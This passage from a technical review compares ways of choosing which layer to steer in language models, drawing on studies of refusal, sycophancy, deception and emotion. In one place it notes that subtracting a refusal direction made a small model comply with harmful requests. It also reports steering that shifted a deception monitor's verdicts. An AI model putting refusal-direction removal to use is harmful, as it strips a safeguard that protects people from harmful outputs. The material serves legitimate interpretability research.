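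These results weaken the case for relying on rank stability. If a layer matters for everything, it will rank highly for every wording and in either half of a split prompt set, so a stable ranking may be weak evidence about the behaviour being studied. One remedy is to score the layers for several unrelated behaviours with the same procedure and compare the results. Suppose layer 6 has a tracing effect of 0.60 for refusal and an average of 0.58 for the other behaviours, while layer 14 has 0.45 and 0.15. Layer 14 is more specific to refusal, even though layer 6 ranks higher for it.

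### Shared layers with separate neurons

Li and Subramani point out that their results apply less directly to steering, which changes a direction in activation space and leaves the components in place. A layer that matters for many tasks can still hold separate information about each of them.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers tested 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution patching at the last prompt token to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons.

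In all four domains, these neurons were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Only the language tasks also had many in the early layers. Ranking layers by how many of these neurons they contain could therefore separate language from reasoning, but probably not social from physical reasoning.

The neurons themselves mostly differed between tasks. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, that means two tasks share about 23% of their neurons if they are in the same domain and 6% if they are not. Two random sets would share only 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

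Han and colleagues then ran cross-ablations on every pair of tasks. They replaced the activations of one task's neurons with the values those neurons take on an altered problem, and measured accuracy on the other task.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
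| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The average of 25.9% is high partly because formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and so for about two thirds of the pairs within a domain. The separation is clear in every domain, but the neurons for social reasoning matter much less than average for other social tasks.

Both studies find that unrelated tasks rely on largely separate neurons. But Han and colleagues don't show whether every prompt of a task uses the same ones. They sum the scores over all of a task's prompts, which can produce a task-specific set even if individual prompts rely mostly on other neurons, as Li and Subramani found in their smaller models. Li and Subramani also suggest that larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent across a task's prompts and specific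 to that task.

Tasks can also use the same components but connect them differently. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared connections in five models using the converse of cross-ablation. They kept the connections that one task needs, gave all the others their values from the corrupted prompt, and measured how well the model still did on a second task. The score is

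[score with only the first task's connections clean − corrupted score] / [clean score − corrupted score]

This is the formula for the tracing effect, with a whole circuit instead of a single site. A high value means the first task's circuit is almost sufficient for the second task.

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words were relatively similar. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out in words were less similar, although both prompts contain the same expression. Arithmetic circuits mostly failed on grammar tasks, and vice versa, even when both tasks were about structure, such as finding which part of an expression to calculate first and which words in a sentence belong together.

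Kisako and colleagues warn that a small overlap between circuits does not prove they are independent, because a few heavily used connections may support several tasks. In one exception, Llama-3.1-8B's circuit for spelling out a sum could also solve it reasonably well. This may be because the researchers fixed the size of the circuits, so the spelling circuit could include connections that spelling doesn't need.

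Attention heads show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues found that related tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, shared many of the heads that promote words describing the task, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. Even when two tasks used the same head, its output often differed between them.

The same layer can therefore be a good choice for steering several behaviours. Choosing that layer won't limit the intervention to one behaviour, so the vector has to. If the vector for refusal also contains some of the direction for another behaviour, steering at the top-ranked layer will change both.

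### Different behaviours under one name

A single name can also cover behaviours that can be told apart at different layers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Sycophantic agreement occurs when, for example, a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees even though it can produce the right answer. Genuine agreement is agreement with a correct claim, and praise is a compliment such as "You are brilliant", whichever answer follows.

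They computed a mean-difference vector for each behaviour at each of Qwen3-30B's 48 layers and compared the vectors by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 from layer 2 to layer 10. Their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The vector for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both others at every layer.

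In the early layers, a vector for sycophantic agreement is a vector for agreement in general, so subtracting it could also discourage the model from agreeing with true claims. Steering only began to work around layer 20, after the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had started to diverge.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered at each layer in three models. They call a layer selective if steering there changes the intended behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as either of the others. The table shows the share of layers that meet this standard:

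| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 54% | 25% | 41% |
| Genuine agreement | 31% | 17% | 28% |
| Praise | 35% | 11% | 63% |

For praise, steering passes the 3-point minimum at about 20 of the 32 layers in Llama but only 4 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B, so a poorly chosen layer is much more likely to fail in Qwen3-4B. Stronger steering would raise these counts.

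The separation also held on harder questions based on common misconceptions, where the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. These results come from steering and mean differences, so they don't show whether causal tracing would rank the layers differently for the three behaviours.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides sycophancy differently, into giving in to the user on facts and on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two forms had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each vector worked about equally well on both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector could change it by only 19. For factual sycophancy, the corresponding changes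 were 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector.

Whether opinion and factual sycophancy share a direction therefore depends on the model. In Llama, treating them separately helped. Baez and colleagues could lower opinion sycophancy to 14% with one vector made from both kinds of example before too many replies became unclassifiable. Using two vectors at separate strengths lowered it to 7%. The same change reduced factual sycophancy only slightly, from 11% to 9%.

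### The best layer for four behaviours in three models

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the best layer for four behaviours in three models of similar size. They did not use plain CAA vectors. They first measured how sensitive the output is to small changes in the steering vector v, using the loss

L(v) = −log P(target token when steering with v)

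The target token signals the behaviour, for example "I" at the start of "I can't help with that". Azizi and colleagues call the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v the steering Hessian. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A tiny change to the vector in a sharp direction can shift the output a lot, and differently for each prompt, while a change in a flat direction has a smaller but more consistent effect. Azizi and colleagues kept only the part of the CAA vector that lies in the flattest directions and scaled it back to the original length.

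They tested this flat vector at three layers for each model and behaviour. The best layer is the one where it pushed the model the wrong way on the fewest inputs. The table lists the layers they tested, with the best in bold and its relative depth in brackets:

| | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 7, 14, **21** (75%) | 8, **16**, 24 (50%) | 8, **15**, 21 (47%) |
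| Less sycophancy | 10, **14**, 16 (50%) | 10, **14**, 16 (44%) | **19**, 20, 21 (59%) |
| Less toxicity | **10**, 16, 22 (36%) | 10, 12, **20** (63%) | 8, 15, **21** (66%) |
| Refusal | 10, 16, **20** (71%) | **10**, 16, 20 (31%) | **8**, 10, 12 (25%) |

Refusal gives the clearest comparison, because Azizi and colleagues tested the same three layers in Qwen and Llama. The highest layer worked best in Qwen and the lowest worked best in Llama. For toxicity, the lowest tested layer worked best in Qwen and the highest worked best in Llama. So neither the model nor the behaviour alone determines the best layer.

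They tested only three layers per cell, so the best layer may be one they didn't test. They describe the best depth for sycophancy as the middle of the model, but in Mistral they tested only layers 19 to 21. For refusal in Mistral, they tested no layers above 12.

It is also unclear how much better the best layers were than the others. Azizi and colleagues give a percentage for each best layer and label it as the share of inputs on which steering went the wrong way, but in ten of the twelve cases it equals the layer's relative depth, so the label is probably a mistake. Plain CAA might favour different layers, since the unmodified vector often pointed the wrong way for three of the four behaviours.

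### Steering methods across 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering methods developed on a few models also work on others. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 simple tasks such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector.

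Experimenters build a function vector from the attention heads with the largest patching effects and add it to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream at the same layer in a prompt without examples. Only function vectors use patching effects to choose components. For both methods, Da Silva and colleagues found the layer by trying every layer.

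They compared the accuracy with each vector to the accuracy when the prompt contains five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy:

| | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
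| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination and, in the second row, also the best strength and number of heads. Even so, function vectors failed to reach half the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations, and task vectors failed in almost a third.

Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. How well function vectors worked showed almost no pattern across models, except that they often did badly at translating from English into another language. Models with further training after pretraining did better with function vectors than their base versions, but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues also compared features such as the number of layers, number of heads and vocabulary size, but none explained which models could be steered.

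The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. For task vectors, accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across layers, so a layer chosen for one model could easily fail in another.

Function vectors also rely on a few heads carrying most of the information about a task, which was not always the case. When Mistral-7B named capitals, the function vector had no effect until it included the top 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. For translation from English, vectors with 64 or 128 heads worked better than smaller ones. Even if a ranking puts the right heads at the top, the vector can therefore be poor if the experimenter keeps too few of them.

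### Why relative depth is only a rough guide

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 then corresponds to layer 40 of 80. There is some support for comparing layers this way. In Venkatesh's three small models, the top layers for good news were all at 53–66% of the depth. Han and colleagues found the important neurons concentrated in the middle-to-late layers across models with different numbers of layers.

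A range that looks narrow as a percentage of depth can include many layers. The range from 53% to 66% covers about 4 layers of a 32-layer model and about 10 layers of an 80-layer model. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the CAA vector worked well at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, only 10% of the depth later.

Comparing layers by relative depth also assumes that every stage of computation lengthens in proportion to the number of layers, but nothing in the architecture requires this. Suppose that any model needs about six layers to interpret a question, and that larger models use their extra layers for later steps. This stage would then end about 19% of the way through a 32-layer model but 8% of the way through an 80-layer model.

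Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 28 or 32 layers, and the best tested layer for refusal ranged from 25% to 71% of the way through the model. This suggests that the number of layers is not the main reason the best layer differs between models. For three of the four behaviours, the best tested layers in Llama and Mistral were within 6 percentage points of each other, while Qwen's was far from both. Differences in training might explain this, but it could also be chance, since there were only three models and three candidate layers in each.

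Relationships between tasks seem to carry over better between models. Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they share, and the rankings from different models had an average Kendall's τ of 0.70. Kisako and colleagues also found moderate agreement between models when they grouped tasks by how well the circuits transfer. This could help a researcher guess which behaviours a steering vector is likely to affect by accident, but not which layer to add it to.

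The layer a study reports as best also depends on its method. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the curvature study found that layer 14 was best, while Bajwa and Poesio found that the best block was layers 6–10. Baez and colleagues searched only the middle third of the same model, roughly layers 11 to 21, because earlier studies had found those layers most effective. Their search excluded layers 6–10, so their choice of a middle layer isn't independent evidence that middle layers are best.

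## How are the layers to steer chosen in practice?

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each layer in turn, score the results on held-out examples and keep the best layer. This layer sweep measures what the practitioner wants, but it can take a lot of compute. For a model with 32 layers, testing five strengths on 50 prompts takes 8,000 steered runs. If the score is the probability of an answer letter, as in the sweep Panickssery and colleagues ran for CAA, each run predicts only one token. If the behaviour shows only in replies of 100 tokens, the model has to generate 800,000 tokens, and a judge has to grade 8,000 replies.

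As with tracing effects, the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the true effect. Testing five steering strengths at each of 32 layers gives 160 scores, so estimating the best setting's true effect requires a separate set of examples.

Many researchers therefore use a quicker measurement to choose the layer or narrow down the candidates. Some of these measurements are causal, meaning that the experimenter changes an activation and observes the output. For others, the experimenter only reads the activations.

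### Taking the vector from the patching peak

In the study of good and bad news, Venkatesh steered at the median of the layers where patching had the largest effect. The effect was the change in a valence score, the average log probability of words like "congratulations" minus that of words like "noted" and "sorry". The steering vector was the average difference between emotional and neutral activations at the last token over 50 random pairs, scaled to length 1. Venkatesh added it to neutral test prompts at strengths from −20 to 20.

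With the good-news vector and α = 10, the valence score rose by 4.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, 3.07 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. With α = −10, 70% to 84% of prompts shifted the other way. The largest model isn't necessarily harder to steer, because all three vectors have length 1 and the same α is a weaker push in a model whose activations are longer.

The bad-news vector worked poorly, possibly because it came from a suitable layer but the wrong token. Venkatesh's maps of patching effects by layer and token show the signal mostly around the words that give the outcome, such as "rejected", and for bad news it peaked in the early layers. Venkatesh took the vector from the last token, which the information may not have reached by those layers.

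The sign of the effect also matters. Patching in bad news should lower the valence score, so the layers that matter have large negative effects. If "largest effect" means the largest positive change, the procedure picks a layer where patching barely lowers the score, or even raises it. Venkatesh calls the peak effect a magnitude, which suggests absolute values, but the definition is ambiguous. Taking absolute values or reversing the sign for bad news avoids the problem.

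### Scoring candidate vectors in reasoning models

Patching needs matched prompts, which are hard to write for some behaviours. For example, a reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers and may backtrack at any point in it, and there is no obvious matching prompt on which it would not backtrack. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* by making a candidate steering vector at every layer and estimating each one's effect.

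They studied three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and four behaviours: expressing uncertainty, testing examples, backtracking and recalling outside knowledge. They generated reasoning chains for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each behaviour. For each layer, they then

1. averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model moves into the behaviour;
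2. subtracted the average over the full dataset, which gave a candidate vector;
3. scaled the vector to the length of the average activation at that layer;
4. estimated how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token prediction.

Step 4 uses the attribution patching formula, with the candidate vector in place of the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. The score is the absolute value of the estimate, averaged over all labelled passages.

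This score measures how much the prediction changes, but not whether it changes towards the behaviour. A vector that makes the model produce an irrelevant word could score as highly as one that makes it backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues found a version of this problem in the Llama model, where the first layers had very high scores but the candidate vectors there were unusually similar to the embeddings of individual tokens. They concluded that these vectors represent particular words more than a way of reasoning, and excluded the early layers. The vectors in Qwen-14B did not show this pattern.

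They then chose the highest-scoring layer among the rest:

| Behaviour | Llama-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Qwen-14B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| Testing examples | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Backtracking | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Recalling knowledge | 12 | 18 | 24 |

The exclusion makes sense, but it means the choice isn't fully automatic. Venhoff and colleagues give no threshold for how similar a vector may be to an embedding, so another researcher could choose a different cutoff.

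It is also unclear which reference they measured the change in prediction from. They describe the change as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but their formulas do not specify the reference distribution. They must have used something other than the model's own unsteered prediction, because the divergence from that would be zero before steering. Zero is the minimum of a KL divergence, so the gradient there would also be zero, and so would the estimate at every layer, yet the scores clearly differ between layers.

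On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors at the chosen layers made the behaviours more frequent, and subtracting the vectors made them less frequent. Venhoff and colleagues did not steer at any other layers, so the results don't show whether the chosen layers are the best ones to steer.

### A score based on steering itself

Bajwa and Poesio selected layers by a score called the normalised indirect effect. The name comes from mediation analysis, but they add a steering vector instead of patching in an activation from another run, so their method is a layer sweep with a fast way of scoring the result.

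The model first reads two example dialogues, each with a verdict on whether the assistant was deceptive. It then reads a dialogue without deception and has to judge it with "YES" or "NO". Let D be the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". The experimenters steer only the tokens of the dialogue being judged and compute

normalised indirect effect = [D(honest dialogue, steered) − D(honest dialogue)] / [D(deceptive dialogue) − D(honest dialogue)]

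As an invented example, suppose D is −0.8 for honest dialogues and 0.6 for deceptive ones, and steering raises D for the honest ones to −0.1. The score is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, so steering moves the model's verdict halfway from honest to deceptive. A score of 1 means that the model's verdict is the same for steered honest dialogues as for deceptive ones.

The formula looks like the one for the tracing effect, but here a layer scores well only if adding a single direction is enough to change the verdict. This test is more relevant to steering than patching is, but it doesn't show which layers the model uses when it isn't steered.

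Bajwa and Poesio steered at each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers with α = 1. Because the effect was spread over several layers, they added up the scores within every window of five neighbouring layers and chose the window with the highest total. This gave layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for both high stakes and sycophancy. The best detection layer fell inside the steering window only for deception, where it was layer 12 (the others were 20 and 19). That match means little, because detection was almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20.

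After choosing the blocks, they steered all five layers together and also had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade how strongly the replies showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. The table shows results with mean-difference vectors:

| Behaviour and test prompts | α | Normalised indirect effect | Grade without steering | Grade with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, scenarios with a reason to lie | 2 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
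| Deception, role play | 2 | 0.35 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| High stakes, prompts similar to the training set | 2 | 1.57 | 4.08 | 7.54 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 2 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 1 | −0.92 | 1.04 | 9.42 |

The verdict and the replies moved together only for high stakes on familiar prompts. In role play, steering shifted the verdict on deception but left the replies' average grade unchanged. For sycophancy, the replies became extremely sycophantic while the verdict moved in the opposite direction. Each grade is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the grader against human raters. Still, these differences are probably too large to be explained by the small sample or grader error.

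The sycophancy result also points to a problem with choosing a block of layers by adding up their individual scores. Bajwa and Poesio added each layer's vector alone with α = 1 and chose layers 6–10 because their shifts towards sycophancy had the largest total of any window. When they added all five vectors together with α = 1, the score was negative, even on prompts of the same kind as the training data (−0.53). The vectors likely overshot, because each one moves the stream by the full difference between the two classes, and the stream keeps what earlier layers added. If the five vectors point in similar directions, the total shift by layer 10 is about five times the intended one. With α = 0.5, the score was positive (0.19). Practitioners who plan to steer a block of layers should therefore score the whole block at the strength they will use.

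A fast readout saves compute only if it predicts the behaviour that matters. For a monitor that asks a model to judge transcripts, the verdict is the behaviour to measure. Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that someone trying to change how a model writes should score some replies before choosing a block.

### Ranking attention heads by their effect on whole replies

Causal patching can also use full replies as its target. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this for three tasks: making a model refuse harmless requests, making it less sycophantic about poems, and making it answer in verse. Their method ranks attention heads from all layers together:

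1. Write 50 pairs of prompts with a minimal difference, such as instructions to plant a flower and instructions to plant a bomb.
2. Save the model's reply to each prompt.
3. Run the original prompt, but replace the output of one head with its output on the contrasting prompt.
4. Measure how likely the model now is to give each of the two saved replies.
5. Average over the pairs, rank the heads, and steer those with the highest scores.

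The score in step 4 is

indirect effect = log P(contrasting reply) − log P(original reply)

where both probabilities are for the original prompt with the patched head. The formula doesn't subtract the difference that exists before patching, but that difference is the same for every head, so the ranking is unaffected.

The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so small effects on many tokens add up. If a patch makes each token of a 128-token reply 1% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 3.6 times as likely. A score based only on the first token would hardly change.

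Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this ranking with two alternatives. One ranks heads by the accuracy of a linear probe on each head's output, as in an earlier method called Inference-Time Intervention. The other picks heads at random. They steered with 12 different shares of the heads, from 1% to 100%, and with ten strengths. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. The table shows the success rate with difference-in-means vectors, averaged over all 120 settings:

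| Task and model | Heads ranked by patching | Heads ranked by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Qwen-14B | **0.46** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Refusal, OLMo-13B | 0.55 | **0.58** | 0.28 |
| Refusal, SOLAR-10.7B | **0.24** | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Less sycophancy, Qwen-14B | **0.78** | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Less sycophancy, OLMo-13B | **0.70** | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Less sycophancy, SOLAR-10.7B | **0.79** | 0.71 | 0.60 |
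| Verse, Qwen-14B | **0.28** | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Verse, OLMo-13B | **0.34** | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Verse, SOLAR-10.7B | **0.46** | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Patching did better than probes in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin. The exception was refusal in OLMo-13B, where probes did slightly better.

Patching's advantage over probes depends heavily on the steering method. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried mean steering, which overwrites a head's output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, and ReFT, which trains a small module to produce the desired replies. With difference-in-means vectors, the average success rate was 0.51 for patching and 0.37 for probes. The corresponding rates were 0.39 and 0.37 with mean steering, and 0.31 and 0.29 with ReFT. With mean steering, probes did much better than patching on verse in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and in SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13).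 Across all 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, patching did better than probes in 18, tied in 3 and did worse in 6.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001 from 3,240 paired comparisons, which make the result look more certain than it is. The comparisons cover only 27 combinations, each tested at 120 settings on the same 50 prompts, so neighbouring results are far from independent and the pattern in the table is better evidence than the p-values.

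The comparison also uses the same prompts to rank the heads, make the vectors and test them. On new datasets, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested only the best of their own selection methods, not the probes. Success rates were 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. The original sycophancy task was too easy to be a good test of selection, because steering a random 3% of the heads in Qwen-14B could succeed every time.

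They tested two variations of the causal ranking. The first, attribution patching, did as well as exact patching, with both averaging 0.40 overall. This matters because Qwen-14B has about 1,600 heads, so exact patching of 50 pairs with two replies each takes about 160,000 runs. The second sets each head's output to zero and measures the change. It averaged 0.26, no better than random heads at 0.27. Like noising, it tests whether the model needs a head, not whether changing the head is enough to produce the behaviour.

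Ranking the heads, even accurately, may be unnecessary. In some models and tasks, adding an unscaled vector to every head worked about as well as adding a stronger one to a selected few. Steering every head also caused little loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. And because the method ranks heads, and the best heads may be spread over many layers, it doesn't show which layer to choose for a vector added to the residual stream.

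### The distance between probing and steering layers

Choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate takes much less compute, but that layer can be far from the best one for steering, as it was for high stakes and sycophancy.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, measured the distance in three models that process text, sound and images. They used probes to read emotions such as joy and anger, then steered at each layer and had a separate classifier measure the emotion in the generated text. Layers are numbered from 0:

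| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The best probing layer came after the best steering layer in two models and before it in the third, so always steering a few layers before the best probing layer wouldn't correct the choice. Probe accuracy and steering performance were still moderately correlated across layers, at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36. Probe accuracy therefore gives some information about where steering works, but the layer where it peaks is a poor choice for steering.

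Wang and colleagues say that steering in the right zone was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer, but that figure compares four layers with one. In Qwen, adding the joy vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.549, while adding it at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. Adding it at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times as much as at layer 27. With 30 prompts, even the effect at layer 18 was only borderline statistically significant, though a larger sweep also found a clear peak there for joy. Layer 27 is also an extreme comparison because it is Qwen's last layer, where a vector can only shift the logits directly.

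In the three models tested, the best steering layers were all between 48% and 74% of the way through. Wang and colleagues call this zone an architectural invariant and recommend it as a starting point for other models. Three models are weak evidence for that, and the result for one of them, MiniCPM, is itself weak. When Wang and colleagues added the joy vector at four layers spread around MiniCPM's supposed best layer, joy rose by only 0.022, which they could not distinguish from zero. If steering hardly works in MiniCPM, the position of its best layer is uncertain too.

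They also tried to predict the best steering layer from probe accuracy:

predicted effect(ℓ) ∝ max(0, probe accuracy(ℓ) − θ) × max(0, layers remaining after ℓ − τ)

The formula is meant to pick a layer where the information is present and enough layers remain to act on it. Wang and colleagues tuned its free thresholds, θ and τ, separately for each model. With this tuning, the formula gave the right layer for Qwen and was one layer off for Phi-4, but it was nine off for MiniCPM. Because the tuning used each model's own steering results, even the exact match for Qwen does not show that the formula can replace a sweep.

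*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives a simpler reason to distrust probes. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained on simple tasks such as completing a sequence was more than 93% accurate at every layer. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, so a classifier can almost always separate two groups, and its accuracy hardly distinguishes the layers. On the sequence task, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, while steering at the best layer raised it by 0.350.

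### The logit lens

Billa recommends another way to read the activations, the logit lens. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally produces the logits after the last layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Billa measures how often the right answer is the top prediction at each layer, across a set of prompts, and recommends steering the layer where this happens most often.

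The logit lens uses the model's fixed unembedding matrix, so it finds the answer only if the activation already points towards the right word. A trained probe can find the answer in any direction of the activation. A steering vector that points towards the right word can raise that word's logit directly.

Billa tested the choice on five tasks in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The table shows how much steering raised the probability of a target answer at the layer each method chose:

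| Task | Best layer in a full sweep | Logit lens | Always the second-to-last layer | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes, such as plurals | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The logit lens almost matches the full sweep, but always steering the second-to-last layer also reaches 97% of the sweep's total effect, without any measurement. The table is therefore stronger evidence that late layers are best for these tasks than that the logit lens is a good way to find the best layer. The logit lens result also depends on excluding the last layer, where the lens behaves unusually. If that layer had been included, it would have been chosen for geography, even though steering there had only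 0.1% of the effect at the best layer.

On the same five tasks, logit-lens accuracy and steering effect remained correlated after Billa controlled for the layer's position (r = 0.51), which suggests that depth doesn't fully explain the relationship. The logit lens also helped predict which concepts can be steered. Billa built 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and compared each concept's highest logit-lens accuracy with its strongest steering effect. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, partly because both values are close to zero for some concepts. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 or higher in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two.

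These tests also favour the logit lens because they measure steering by the probability of one particular next word, which a vector added late in the model can shift directly. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was at zero for the first 16 layers on all five tasks, and steering at the middle layer did almost nothing. Sycophancy or refusal in a long reply doesn't correspond to a single word, and several studies have steered such behaviours at middle or early layers. Billa suggests extending the measure to several tokens or sets of words, but leaves this for future work.

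### Separation along the steering direction

A third kind of reading measures how far apart the examples with and without the behaviour are along the steering vector itself. Project each activation onto the vector, which gives one number per example. The separation index d′ is usually defined as

d′ = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / typical standard deviation within a group

Suppose the two groups have means of 3 and 1 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ = 2. At a later layer the means are 12 and 8, but the standard deviation is 4, so d′ = 1. The gap between the means is twice as large at the later layer, but the groups overlap more. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes layers comparable when activations grow with depth.

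Unlike probe accuracy, d′ has no ceiling, so two layers where a classifier makes no mistakes can still have d′ values of 5 and 10. It also tests the direction the practitioner will add, while a trained probe may rely on a different one. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) reports that d′ reliably identified the best steering layer in Gemma-2-9B-IT on five sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. This evidence covers only one model and one question format, and steering can affect multiple-choice answers very differently from open-ended replies.

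*LayerNavigator* (2025) combines separation with consistency, which is how well the differences within individual pairs of examples agree. It is meant mainly for choosing several layers at once, where a sweep would have to try too many combinations.

Billa's refusal experiment gives some support to using separation as a guide for open-ended text. Refusal has no single right answer to track with the logit lens, so Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across the eight layers where Billa also steered, steering tended to have a stronger effect where separation was better (ρ = 0.945). Subtracting the direction at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply with harmful requests, but subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. However, both separation and the steering effect were high from layer 8 onwards, so the test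 is better for distinguishing late layers from early ones than for picking the best late layer.

Like probe accuracy, separation can stay high at layers too late to change the output. None of these results shows whether d′ would have avoided the late peaks Wang and colleagues found with probes.

### Compute and evidence

The table compares the methods for a 32-layer model, with 100 prompt pairs and a single steering strength. It leaves out the compute needed to make the steering vectors.

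| Method | Signal | Additional compute | Evidence for the chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sweep | Change in the behaviour | 3,200 steered runs, possibly with full replies to grade | Measures the target directly |
| Activation patching | Effect of an activation from another prompt | 3,200 patched runs | Steering worked for good news, but Venkatesh tried no other layers |
| Attribution patching of candidate vectors | Estimated change in the next token | A forward and a backward pass per example | Steering worked in three models, but Venhoff and colleagues tried no other layers |
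| Normalised indirect effect of steering | Change in the model's yes-or-no verdict | 3,200 steered runs of one token each | Often disagreed with graded replies |
| Probe accuracy | How well a classifier reads the behaviour | Training 32 small classifiers | Peaked 7 to 10 layers from the best steering layer in three models |
| Separation (d′, LayerNavigator) | Distance between the groups relative to their spread | Almost none | For d′, found the best layer on five datasets in one model |
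| Logit lens | Whether the right word already comes out on top | 32 matrix multiplications per example, about 10% on top of an ordinary run | Close to a sweep on five single-word tasks, but so was a fixed late layer |

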